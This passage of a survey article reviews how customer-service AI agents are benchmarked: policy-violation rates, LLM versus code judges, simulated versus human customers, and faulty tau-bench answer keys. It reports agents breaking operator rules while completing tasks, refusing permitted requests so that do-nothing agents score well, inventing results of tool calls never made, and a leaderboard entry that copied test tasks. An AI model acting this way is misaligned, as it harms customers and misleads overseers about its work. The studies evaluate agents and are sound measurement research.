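where $C_t$ is 1 if the agent completed task $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $V_t$ is the number of violations. An agent that completes three of four tasks but breaks a rule in one of the three has a completion rate of 75% and a CuP of 50%.

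Levy and colleagues tested three publicly available agents running on GPT-4o. On average, the agents completed 24.3% of tasks and had a CuP of 15.0%, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. The gap between the two rates was smallest for WebVoyager, which completed 12.8% of tasks and had a CuP of 10.3%. The researchers attribute this to the agent rarely getting far enough for the rules to apply, not to better adherence. A small gap is therefore evidence of adherence only if the completion rate is high.

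CuP fell from 18.2% on tasks with one active rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while plain completion hardly changed. Some decline is inevitable because each extra rule is another chance to fail, but real companies have far more than five rules. The scores are also higher than they would be on a single attempt, because a task counted as a success if any of three attempts succeeded. In only 2% to 5% of tasks did all three attempts succeed without a violation.

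### VAKRA: forbidden tools and sources

*VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026), also from IBM, tests a narrower kind of policy, which limits the tools and document collections an agent may use for a question. The full benchmark has over 8,000 working tools in 62 domains. Its hardest part has about 650 questions, of which 244 come with a policy. Many of these questions need several steps and combine database lookups with document searches. For example, an agent might have to find a player's name in a sports database and then look for a biography in a document collection. If the policy forbids using that collection, the agent should say it can't answer.

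VAKRA grades each attempt in stages, and a failure at one stage ends the process:

1. The software reruns the agent's tool calls and checks whether they returned all the necessary information. An LLM judge decides unclear cases.
2. An LLM judge checks whether the final answer is correct and follows from the tool results.
3. For questions with a policy, a program checks whether the agent used a forbidden source.

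GPT-5.5 scored highest on this part of the benchmark, with only 26.0%. The results depend heavily on what the policy does to the question:

| Model | No policy | Policy doesn't affect the answer | Policy makes the question unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.9% | 40.7% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.8% | 25.9% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.5% | 31.5% | 2.4% |

These models scored higher with an irrelevant policy than with none (though on different questions), so a policy alone doesn't seem to cause trouble. They fail when they have to recognise that the policy leaves them without an answer. The percentages in the last column fit a total of 82 questions, so Opus 4.7 probably got two right and GPT-5.5 four. Naik and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.7 doesn't notice the problem and forces an answer. The best of the 11 models scored 17.1% on these questions, or 14 of 82.

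### How many successes break a rule

SOPBench and VAKRA include policy adherence in their pass rates. The studies below report success rates both with and without counting adherence. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents act on behalf of patients in long tasks.

| Test | Reached the goal | Reached it with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| ST-WebAgentBench, three agents | 24.3% | 15.0% |
| BABA-Bench, all models | 46.7% | 33.8% |
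| BABA-Bench, Claude Opus 5 | 81.6% | about 52% |
| τ-bench, all four attempts (Cao and colleagues) | 18–58% | 2–24% |

The gaps aren't directly comparable, because a test with more rules or a stricter judge will find more violations. But the BABA-Bench results show that the problem persists in recent models. Claude Opus 5 reached the goal most often, but it broke a rule in 36% of the runs where it reached the goal. Across all models, 254 runs reached the goal but broke a rule, which is a serious fault in work for a patient, and in 164 of these the agent lacked a permission it needed.

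Violations also became more common as tasks got harder, occurring in 11% of the successful runs on light tasks and 45% on hard ones. A company that tests an agent on simple requests may therefore underestimate how often it will violate policy on harder ones. Counting violations also changed the rankings, moving Kimi K3 from fourth by outcome alone to a tie for seventh.

### Code and LLM judges

Code works well for checking rules about actions and records. It can determine whether an agent confirmed a customer's age before booking a test, and it gives the same result every time. It can also catch errors that a reader of the conversation would miss. In one *OfficePrism* (2026) case, an agent had to turn off a user's automatic email replies. It chose the right account, called the right tool and reported success, but it stored the new setting as the wrong type of data. Only a check of the database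 revealed the error, which the user would have had no reason to look for.

The drawback is that somebody has to turn every rule into code, and some rules don't translate well. ST-WebAgentBench checks whether the agent asks for consent by measuring how closely its message matches the wording of a required template, so an agent that asks a clear question in its own words could fail. The simulated user also approves every request automatically, so the benchmark never tests whether the agent stops when the user says no.

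An LLM judge can recognise consent in any wording and can compare an agent's statements about a policy with the policy itself. But a judge that misreads a rule will report violations that never happened. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three agents in the study by Cao and colleagues, and the researchers reviewed only 131 cases by hand, so the upper end of their 27–78% range deserves some caution. In the comparison by Koren and colleagues, judges agreed best with the human annotator when counting how many policy rules a task would violate (correlations of 0.55 to 0.67). This is encouraging for the use of LLM judges in testing policy adherence, although the judges rated tasks rather than agents' behaviour.

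The best approach is probably to check rules with code where possible and use a judge for the rest. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does this in a test of business workflows. It checks the final records with code, whatever steps the agent took to produce them, and adds yes-or-no questions about the agent's reply in 30 cases where the records aren't enough to decide the grade.

Neither method would have settled the Opus 4.5 case. Code based on the wording of the airline's policy would have passed the upgrade, but code based on the policy's purpose would not. An LLM judge would have had to choose between the same two readings. The designers have to decide which reading they intend and tell the agent.

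### Agents that refuse too much

An agent that refuses every request will break few rules, so it would score highly on a test that only counts violations. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% on its retail tasks.

SOPBench handles refusals well because it includes both customers who qualify for an action and customers who don't. An agent that refuses everyone fails every case in which it should have acted. Completion under policy also gives no credit for an unfinished task. However, ST-WebAgentBench separately reports a risk ratio, the number of violations divided by the number of rules, and an agent that does nothing would score well on most of it.

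Models earn credit on VAKRA's unanswerable questions by refusing, so a high score on them could mean that a model understands the policy or that it refuses too readily. The model that scored 17.1% on them scored 15.5% on the whole multi-source part, compared with GPT-5.5's 26.0%. In IntellAgent, an agent that refuses a permitted request departs from the expected behaviour, and the simulated customer should end the conversation as a failure. But the final report lists broken rules, so it may omit a needless refusal that breaks none.

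Even a correct refusal can be unhelpful. In the original airline tasks, an agent could pass by refusing to change a basic economy ticket and saying nothing more, even though the customer might have been glad to pay for an upgrade.

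## How far simulated users resemble people

In benchmarks from ToolSandbox to τ-Voice, a language model plays the customer, mainly because this is cheap and easy to repeat. Barres and colleagues put the cost of one run through all three τ²-bench domains at about $40 for the agent and simulated customer combined. Using people would take much longer. Researchers who tested τ-bench's retail tasks with human participants allowed 35 to 40 minutes for every four tasks. At that pace, τ²-bench's 279 tasks would take people more than 40 hours, and measuring pass^4 requires at least four runs. People who repeat a call also know what the agent will ask, whereas a simulator starts afresh each time.

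A simulated user can distort an agent's score in two ways. It can make mistakes, such as hanging up before the agent has finished, causing a good agent to fail. It can also follow its instructions perfectly and still be easier or harder to serve than a real customer. The second problem is harder to spot because nothing in the conversation looks wrong.

### Mistakes by the simulator

Barres and colleagues counted the simulated customer's mistakes by having two annotators review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. The annotators checked whether each of the customer's turns followed the general guidelines and the task's instructions, used tools correctly and continued the conversation naturally.

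| Domain | Conversations | With any error | With an error that blocked the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

Many of the errors were harmless breaches of the turn-taking rules. In one blocking error, the simulator was instructed to ask for a human agent if an outbound flight was unavailable, but when the flight was unavailable, it told the agent to look for another one. In another, from a retail conversation, the simulator confirmed a change to an order and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could make the change.

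When a simulated user blocks a task, the agent is scored as failing it. If GPT-4.1, as the simulated user, blocked 13% of airline tasks whichever agent it talked to, even a perfect agent would average only 87%.

Giving the simulator tools seems to have reduced its errors. In the retail and airline tasks, it has only its written instructions, and it sometimes invents or misstates a detail such as a payment method. In the telecom tasks, it can look up the answer on the simulated phone instead of making one up, and it can act only in ways the phone allows. In all eight telecom errors, the simulated customer agreed to be transferred to a human but left before the agent had made the transfer.

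The drop in total errors from 40% in retail to 16% in telecom is too large to be chance, but the difference in blocking errors is only three conversations. Telecom customers also have a simpler goal, to get the phone working. Barres and colleagues had not yet given tools to the retail and airline customers, a test that would have shown how much the tools themselves contribute.

Developers can now automate this kind of check. *J-tau* (2026), which presents a Japanese benchmark of the same type, used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the mistakes made by three candidate simulators. *J-tau* chose GLM-5.2, which made no fewer mistakes when the agent was also GLM-5.2.

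### People in the customer's place

Two studies from early 2026 replaced τ-bench's simulator with people and kept its tools and automatic grading. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used 18 retail tasks. They ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from zero successes to five. They removed names and personality traits from the instructions. Each participant did four tasks in a chat window and could talk naturally but not invent facts.

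In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used all 165 original tasks. Three separate groups of participants each played the customer in every task, producing 495 conversations, and 31 language models played the same customers.

| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Nine groups, most of about 40 people, in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria | 451 adults in the US |
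| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Success with people | 45.2% (US participants) | 63.6% |
| Success with simulators | 50.0% (GPT-4o) | Up to 77.8% |

In the first study, the averages are fairly close, but they hide larger differences between tasks. US participants succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the tasks that had always failed with the simulator, and in only 39.0% of attempts at those that had succeeded 60% of the time. To capture such differences, Seshadri and colleagues calculate a calibration error:

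$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_i w_i\,|h_i - s_i|$$

Here $h_i$ is the success rate with people at difficulty level $i$, $s_i$ is the success rate with the simulator, and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level. For US participants, the measure came to 15.1 points. This is about three times the difference between the average success rates, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in an average.

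Some of this error comes from the way the researchers sorted the tasks. Bad luck may be part of the reason a task fails five times in a row, and its success rate would probably rise a little in new runs with the same simulator. But luck can't explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because GPT-4o averaged 67.8% over all the retail tasks, and new runs should have moved those tasks up towards that figure. With only three tasks per level, though, one odd task could account for much of the drop.

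The second study sorted tasks by their average success across all the simulators, which largely avoids the problem. The agent scored higher with most general-purpose models than with people. It scored lower with four smaller models trained to imitate people, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute to those models' trouble following complicated instructions. The agent's score of 63.6% with people may be slightly too high, because GPT-5 screened the participants' conversations for poor role-playing, and a screen like that can also remove the vague or careless customers that a real company has to serve.

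Three simulators (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Next-80B) predicted the results with calibration errors of 8.1 to 8.7 points, close to the 8.1-point error between two groups of participants. GPT-3.5 Turbo's error was 33.9 points.

### Polite and forthcoming

The simulators talked quite differently from people. These are the shares of the customer's messages with each feature in the second study:

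| Feature | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switches to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one retail task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, ZIP code and order number. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the same details in full sentences and said it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the participant took eight. In another task, when the agent opened the wrong booking, the participant repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else to try.

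Seshadri and colleagues found the same tendency in their simulator, which used polite expressions in 39.2% of its turns, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), annotators judged real customers in τ²-bench retail conversations to be human 80.0% of the time and the default simulator 46.5% of the time. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large gap outside customer service too, for 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks.

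Zhou, Sun and colleagues combine their measurements into an index from 0 to 100. For each feature, they compare the simulator's average $M$ with the human average $H$:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

For politeness, GPT-4o's 49.0% and people's 15.3% give a similarity score of 48. The index averages four groups of such features with the calibration result and a measure of how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. One group of people scored 92.7 against the others, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models don't reliably score higher. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

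The index measures more than the accuracy of the benchmark score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 but was among the three best at predicting whether the agent would succeed with people. The calibration error, which makes up only a sixth of the index, is more useful to a developer who only wants to know the success rate.

Prompting doesn't easily fix the behaviour. In a test on 50 tasks, the researchers asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. The index fell by about six points, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

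The simulators' ratings of the agent after each conversation also matched people's poorly. On a three-point scale of how human the agent seemed, GPT-5.1's ratings averaged 1.11 points higher than people's, more than half the range. People's ratings were only weakly related to τ-bench's grades, and people thought 70.6% of the attempts that τ-bench failed had succeeded. Customers can't see whether the agent changed the right record, so this disagreement doesn't show that the grades were wrong.

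Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with people. They blamed the user alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. People misread their instructions or did only part of what was asked. A developer who reads only simulated failures to decide what to fix will concentrate on the agent's execution and may neglect its handling of confused customers.

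### Differences between groups of users

Seshadri and colleagues recruited White Americans who mostly speak Standard American English and Black Americans who mostly speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age bands. Participants in the other countries were all aged 18 to 34.

| Group | Success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
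| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |

The 11-point difference between the two American groups remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. They found no significant differences between countries. The 19-point gap among older Americans is less certain, because only 22 AAVE speakers aged 55 or over took part.

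The agent chose the right action but got its details wrong in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2% with speakers of Standard American English. The study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups, since race and dialect went together in the recruitment. Whatever the cause, the simulator's 50.0% was almost exactly right on average for one group and about 11 points too high for the other, so a company relying on it would not know that some of its customers were getting worse service.

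Changing the simulator's instructions reduced its calibration error for some groups and increased it for others. When Seshadri and colleagues told it to be polite sparingly, the error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it an Indian name and city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and city increased the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

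### Uncooperative customers

Designers can deliberately make simulated users more difficult if ordinary ones are too easy to serve. Shim and colleagues rebuilt part of MultiWOZ for agents that call tools, and added four kinds of awkward behaviour to the simulated users there and in τ-bench. They based the behaviours on marketing research and real chat logs. Agents scored lower with these users. Missing information doesn't explain the drop, because the researchers separately checked that the user still gave the agent everything it needed and reran any conversation that failed.

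The table gives the average loss across five models and both benchmarks, relative to each model's score with a cooperative user. The last two columns are success rates on τ-bench.

| Behaviour | What the user does | Average loss | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Answers clearly | – | 45.5% | 41.4% |
| Unavailable services | Adds requests that the tools can't fulfil, such as a window seat on a train | 12% | 41.7% | 36.8% |
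| Going off topic | Makes small talk and complains if the agent ignores it | 29% | 39.5% | 32.3% |
| Impatience | Gets angry after a failure or delay and stays cynical | 11% | 45.1% | 37.6% |
| Incomplete messages | Writes a few words or sends a message before finishing it | 18% | 45.4% | 39.3% |

Small talk reduced agents' performance the most. Agents dealing with it more often failed to make a necessary booking or tool call, and each complaint from an ignored user used up more of the 30 steps allowed. Angry users had a smaller effect. Agents apologised to them far more often, which used up steps, and the models that apologised most tended to have larger drops in performance. When services were unavailable, some models kept fetching the same documentation, and Qwen3-235B more often invented the results of calls it had never made.

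GPT-4.1-mini performed well with most single user behaviours but not with combinations of them. On the MultiWOZ tasks, its success rate fell from 92.7% to 76.1% when users both went off topic and sent incomplete messages.

These results come from a stress test in which every user is difficult in a chosen way, so they don't show how much an agent's success rate would fall with a normal mix of customers. Nine annotators preferred the new simulator's conversations about 70% of the time over those of a simulator that was only given a description of the behaviour in its prompt, but nobody compared either simulator with real difficult customers. Most of the models were also small. GPT-4.1-nano's success rate on τ-bench was only 12.0% with cooperative users, so a drop of a few percentage points is a large relative loss.

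Training agents on conversations with difficult users helps. When Shim and colleagues trained a small Qwen model only on cooperative conversations, it succeeded 91.6% of the time with cooperative users but 61.2% when users asked for unavailable services. Adding difficult users to the training raised the second figure to 85.7% without lowering the first.

It is less clear that training agents on more varied simulated customers helps them with real people. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, 36 participants had 239 conversations with two versions of an agent. The version trained partly on such customers succeeded in 36.4% of its conversations, and the other version succeeded in 29.5%. With about 120 conversations per version, this difference could be due to chance, although the gap was clearer when the researchers compared results within the same tasks.

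### What survives a change of simulator

Changing only the model that plays the customer can move a score by more than the gap between simulators and people. With GPT-4o as the agent on all the retail tasks, Seshadri and colleagues measured these success rates over three runs:

| Simulated customer | Success |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
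| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The 23.7-point change for GLM-4.5-Air described earlier was an extreme case of the same effect. Chang and colleagues tested four agents in three domains with three simulators, and every agent scored highest in every domain when Claude Sonnet 5 simulated the user. An operator therefore can't infer from an absolute score what share of real customers the agent would satisfy.

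Rankings are more stable across simulators. In the same experiment, all three simulators produced the same order of the four agents in telecom. An early version of Rufus-Air came first in retail each time, but its lead was only 0.2 points with Sonnet 5 as the simulator. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), a test of assistants that offer help unprompted, also found the same order of four assistants with three different simulated users. A stable order was easy to get in that test because the assistants ranged from GPT-5 to a model with four billion parameters.

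A simulator could still favour particular agents. In *EIBench* (2026), which tests how models manage a user's emotions, each of two simulators gave a higher score to the model it ran on. Training can have a similar effect. Bao and colleagues trained one agent with a small simulator and another with a larger one. After four rounds through the training tasks, each agent beat the other when tested with the simulator it had trained with, by margins of 3.9 and 8.8 points. Each agent was trained only once and tested on 34 tasks, so the sizes of these margins are uncertain. But a developer who trains an agent with a benchmark's own simulator may gain points that wouldn't carry over to another customer.

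In both studies that put people in τ-bench's customer role, people talked to only one agent, so neither study can show whether people would rank agents as simulators do. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested this on different tasks, in which users and agents build things such as web apps and games. They ranked nine agents by real users' satisfaction and compared that ranking with those from six simulators. The best simulator's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.67 with the real users' ranking, meaning it put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5, which behaved most like real users as a group, got 26 pairs right. The τ²-bench simulator did worse than either.

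Some of the disagreement may come from the comparison, because a language model inferred users' satisfaction from their reactions and the real sessions covered different tasks. Even so, getting the order wrong for 6 to 10 of 36 pairs is enough to make a narrow leaderboard lead doubtful. A 20-point lead with several simulators is much safer evidence.

The τ-bench studies are also a limited guide to current scores because they used agents that now have successors and the original tasks, some of which have faulty answer keys. Faulty tasks should affect results with people and simulators to a similar extent, so they cast more doubt on the success rates than on the comparison. An agent that handles vague requests better than GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 might show a smaller gap between its scores with people and with simulators. The participants were also playing a part, and a customer who has actually lost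 money on an order may be more persistent or angrier than someone reading about it.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest still using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

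## Faulty tasks and what audits found

Even with a perfect simulated customer, an agent can fail a task because the answer key is wrong, or pass one without doing anything. The τ-bench airline tasks are a good case study because there are only 50 of them and several groups have checked them in turn.

### An agent that does nothing

In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten benchmarks, including τ-bench. One part of the checklist covers task validity, meaning that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Another covers outcome validity, meaning that a passing grade indicates success. The rest covers reporting, such as whether developers give margins of error. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

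The 38% that an idle agent scores on the airline tasks comes from this work. It is higher than the 35.2% that GPT-4o scored in the original τ-bench results. In 19 of the 50 tasks, the policy forbids what the customer wants, so an agent that ends the conversation at once leaves the database in the correct state. It also passes the check on its messages, because these tasks don't require any particular text. The idle agent passes the same tasks every time, so its pass^k stays at 38% as $k$ increases, whereas a real agent's score falls.

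Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that sends the customer the entire database. It passes a few more tasks, in which the grader searches for text that appears in the database. It scores 40% on airline tasks and 9.6% on retail tasks.

GPT-4o solved some tasks that required a change and failed some of the others by making a forbidden one, so its lower score doesn't mean it was less capable than an idle program. The idle agent's result also makes ordinary scores harder to interpret. An agent that scores 60% has passed 30 tasks, but as few as 11 of those may have required it to change anything. Developers could avoid this problem by reporting scores for the two kinds of task separately.

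Zhu and colleagues gave τ-bench full marks on all ten checklist items for task validity, including correct answers and solvable tasks, because the τ-bench paper described checking them by hand. But in November 2025, researchers at Amazon reported that many of the answers were wrong.

### The $150 certificate

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every airline and retail task by hand and listed corrections to the answer keys of 24 airline tasks. In one of these, a customer named Ethan Martin has a delayed flight. The policy lets the agent offer a travel certificate for a delay only after it has confirmed the facts, and only if the customer changes or cancels the booking. Ethan wants to do neither, but in the original key the agent sends him a $150 certificate. In the corrected key, the agent looks up his profile and booking and sends nothing.

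| What the agent does | Original key | Corrected key |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the booking and explains that no certificate is due | Fail | Pass |
| Sends a $150 certificate | Pass | Fail |
| Does nothing | Fail | Pass |

The original answer key rewarded agents for breaking the policy that the benchmark is meant to test. The correction fixes this but creates another task that an agent can pass by doing nothing.

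The 24 corrections fall roughly into these groups:

| Fault in the original key | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong detail | 7 | The key books seats for the wrong passengers. |
| Forbidden or premature change | 7 | The key cancels a booking before the customer has compared the flight times. |
| Only one of several good outcomes accepted | 5 | A booking with no bags passes, but the same booking with three free bags fails. |
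| Necessary change missing | 4 | The customer wants to move a trip to later dates, but the key contains no change. |
| Unnecessary steps | 1 | The key includes flight searches that have nothing to do with the request. |

Corrections that only remove an unnecessary search shouldn't affect any score, because a search changes neither the final database nor the text that the grader looks for in the agent's messages. At least one correction looks doubtful. In that task, a customer says that someone has already approved a cancellation by phone. The original key had the agent look up the booking and leave it alone, while the corrected key has the agent cancel it. Few operators would want an agent to cancel a booking on the customer's word alone, and τ-Knowledge counts a similar mistake as a failure.

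Cuadron and colleagues also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions were too vague. For example, an instruction might tell the customer to pay with "the credit card" when two are on file and the grader accepts only one.

### Scores before and after correction

Amazon released the corrected tasks, with clearer instructions, as τ-Bench Verified. These are average success rates over three runs:

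| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

On the original airline tasks, the three models are within six points of each other and GPT-5 is last, but on the corrected tasks GPT-5 is first and leads Qwen3-235B by 20 points. Faulty answer keys probably hurt GPT-5 most because an agent that follows the policy closely will fail a task whose answer key violates the policy. Claude Opus 4.5 also gained more than Sonnet 4.5 when Anthropic corrected the airline tasks. But some of the improvement must come from the clearer instructions, and the paper doesn't measure the two effects separately.

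Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the faults limited scores to about 70% in airline and 92% in retail. The airline limit is higher than 52%, the share of tasks without faults, because an agent can pass some of the 24 faulty tasks by happening to make the choice in the answer key.

Faulty tasks can also mislead developers about whether a new method works. SABER is a safeguard that reminds the agent of the relevant rules before it changes the database and asks the customer to confirm. With SABER, GPT-5 gained 17 points on the original airline tasks but only 3 on the corrected ones. The paper describes the gains as consistently larger on corrected tasks, which is true of Qwen3-235B in both domains but not of GPT-5 in airline. Perhaps asking the customer helped GPT-5 resolve vague instructions that the corrected tasks had already clarified.

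Many of the corrections in Sierra's March 2026 release came from this audit, and others from contributors including Anthropic. EvalScope's *tau3 bench* reports 75 or more fixes in the airline, retail and banking tasks, whereas Sierra's announcement mentions airline, retail and telecom. Airline scores from before this release usually include the faulty tasks, unless the developer had corrected them independently.

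### Princeton's 26 tasks

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the 24 faulty tasks instead of correcting them. The Princeton researchers took the number from Amazon's audit, so it doesn't independently confirm that nearly half the tasks were faulty. Removing the tasks avoids relying on doubtful corrections, but it leaves only 26 tasks. The highest success rate among the 13 agents on Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page is 58.8%, and the highest on its *τ-bench (airline, clean)* page is 83.1%.

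An idle agent may score even higher on the smaller set than on the original. The original key left the database unchanged in only four of the 24 tasks that Cuadron and colleagues corrected. If Princeton removed the same 24, at least 15 of the 19 tasks that an idle agent passes are among the remaining 26. The idle agent would then score at least 58%, higher than five of the 13 agents on the page. Princeton doesn't list this baseline, but it would be useful to add.

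In December 2025, Princeton also removed the "Few Shot" agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agent's worked examples included tasks from the test. A model with such examples in its prompt may be able to copy the answer. Checking the tasks could not have revealed this, since the fault was in the agent's own files. Other developers could make the same mistake because the tasks and answers are public, and Zhu and colleagues had already marked τ-bench down for having no protection against such leaks.

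### The sampling error of 50 tasks

Even if every answer key were right, 50 tasks would give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate. If an agent succeeds on a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 56% on 50 tasks, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.56 \times 0.44 / 50}$, or 7.0 percentage points. The true rate on similar tasks will usually be within two standard errors of the score, which here means between about 42% and 70%. The table gives the standard error in percentage points for other scores and numbers of tasks.

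| Number of tasks | Score of 50% | Score of 80% | Score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 (Princeton's clean set) | 9.8 | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| 50 (airline) | 7.1 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 115 (retail) | 4.7 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

The difference between two scores has a larger error than either score alone. If two agents score around 50% on separate sets of 50 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points, so a gap of less than 20 points could easily be due to chance. Telling apart two agents that score around 80% and differ by 5 points would take about 500 tasks each.

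Agents on a leaderboard attempt the same tasks, so two agents can be compared somewhat more precisely by counting the tasks that only one of them solves. The top eight entries on Princeton's leaderboard score between 48% and 56%, with one run each, so first and eighth place are four tasks apart. Suppose the leader solves eight tasks that the other agent fails, and fails four that the other solves. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 39% of the time. Even if the leader solved every task the other did and four more, equally good agents would produce a split that uneven one time in eight. The leaderboard therefore gives no good reason to prefer the first agent to the eighth.

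Repeating the tasks averages out luck within each task, but five attempts at each of 50 tasks give much less information than one attempt at each of 250. An agent that always solves the same 30 of the 50 tasks will score 60% every time, and its success rate on new tasks will still be uncertain by about 7 points.

Large differences in score are still meaningful. Among the corrected airline scores, GPT-5's 20-point lead over Qwen3-235B is just about large enough to be convincing, but its 7-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4 is too small. Princeton's leaderboard lists o4-mini with high reasoning effort twice, at 56% and 18%. Chance can't explain that 38-point gap, which probably comes from the software around the model.

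### Reliability on the cleaned tasks

Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure more than the average success rate, so they ran each of the 26 tasks five times and added further runs under altered conditions. They measured four aspects of reliability:

| Aspect | What they measured | How |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether results, steps and costs stay the same | Repeat each task |
| Robustness | How much of the normal success rate survives changed conditions | Make tools fail, change data formats or reword the instructions |
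| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Ask for its confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Have an LLM judge read the full record |

For the consistency of results, let $p_t$ be the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeed. The score over $T$ tasks is

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_{t} p_t\,(1 - p_t)$$

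With five attempts, a task contributes 1 if all of them succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one result differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. Two agents with the same 60% success rate can therefore score 1 and 0.04, if the first always solves the same 60% of tasks and never the rest, while the second solves every task three times out of five.

Unlike pass^k, this measure gives high scores to consistent failure. The least accurate agent on Princeton's clean page succeeds only 32.1% of the time but has the second-highest consistency score, 0.69. Another agent scores only 0.50 but succeeds 78.5% of the time, so it would serve far more customers. An agent that did nothing would score a perfect 1, so the measure is only useful alongside the success rate.

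The scale can also mislead. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt would average 0.20 over five attempts, not 0, because some tasks would come out the same way by luck. The lowest score on the page, 0.31, is not far above that. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time can't score below 0.81. So the measure depends more on the success rate than Rabanser and colleagues suggest.

Predictability matters if an operator wants people to check the doubtful cases. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds 80% of the time when it says it is 80% confident. But an agent that succeeds in 80% of conversations could say "80%" after every one and be well calibrated, which wouldn't help anyone decide which conversations to check. Rabanser and colleagues also measure discrimination, the chance that a successful attempt received a higher confidence rating than a failed one. A score of 0.5 is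 no better than guessing. On the clean tasks, the 13 agents range from 0.42 to 0.75, and five are below 0.5, so for many of them stated confidence is a poor guide to which cases to review.

Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. The most common safety violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare but serious violation.

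Removing the faulty tasks improved predictability more than the other aspects of reliability. A wrong answer key can make an agent look overconfident when it solves a task and confidently says so, because the benchmark marks its solution as a failure. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so the faulty tasks don't explain the agents' weaknesses there.

### Rules that the corrected tasks rarely test

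Correct answer keys don't guarantee that a benchmark tests the whole policy. In August 2026, Koren and colleagues at IBM published a way to assess this with LLM judges, without running any agents. They used four measures:

- **Match with the description**, from 1 to 10: does the expected behaviour fit what the customer wants?
- **Match with the policy**, from 1 to 10: does the expected behaviour follow the operator's rules and include every required step?
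- **Violations per task**: how many rules would the customer's requests break, on average?
- **Violation coverage**: what share of the rules would at least three tasks break?

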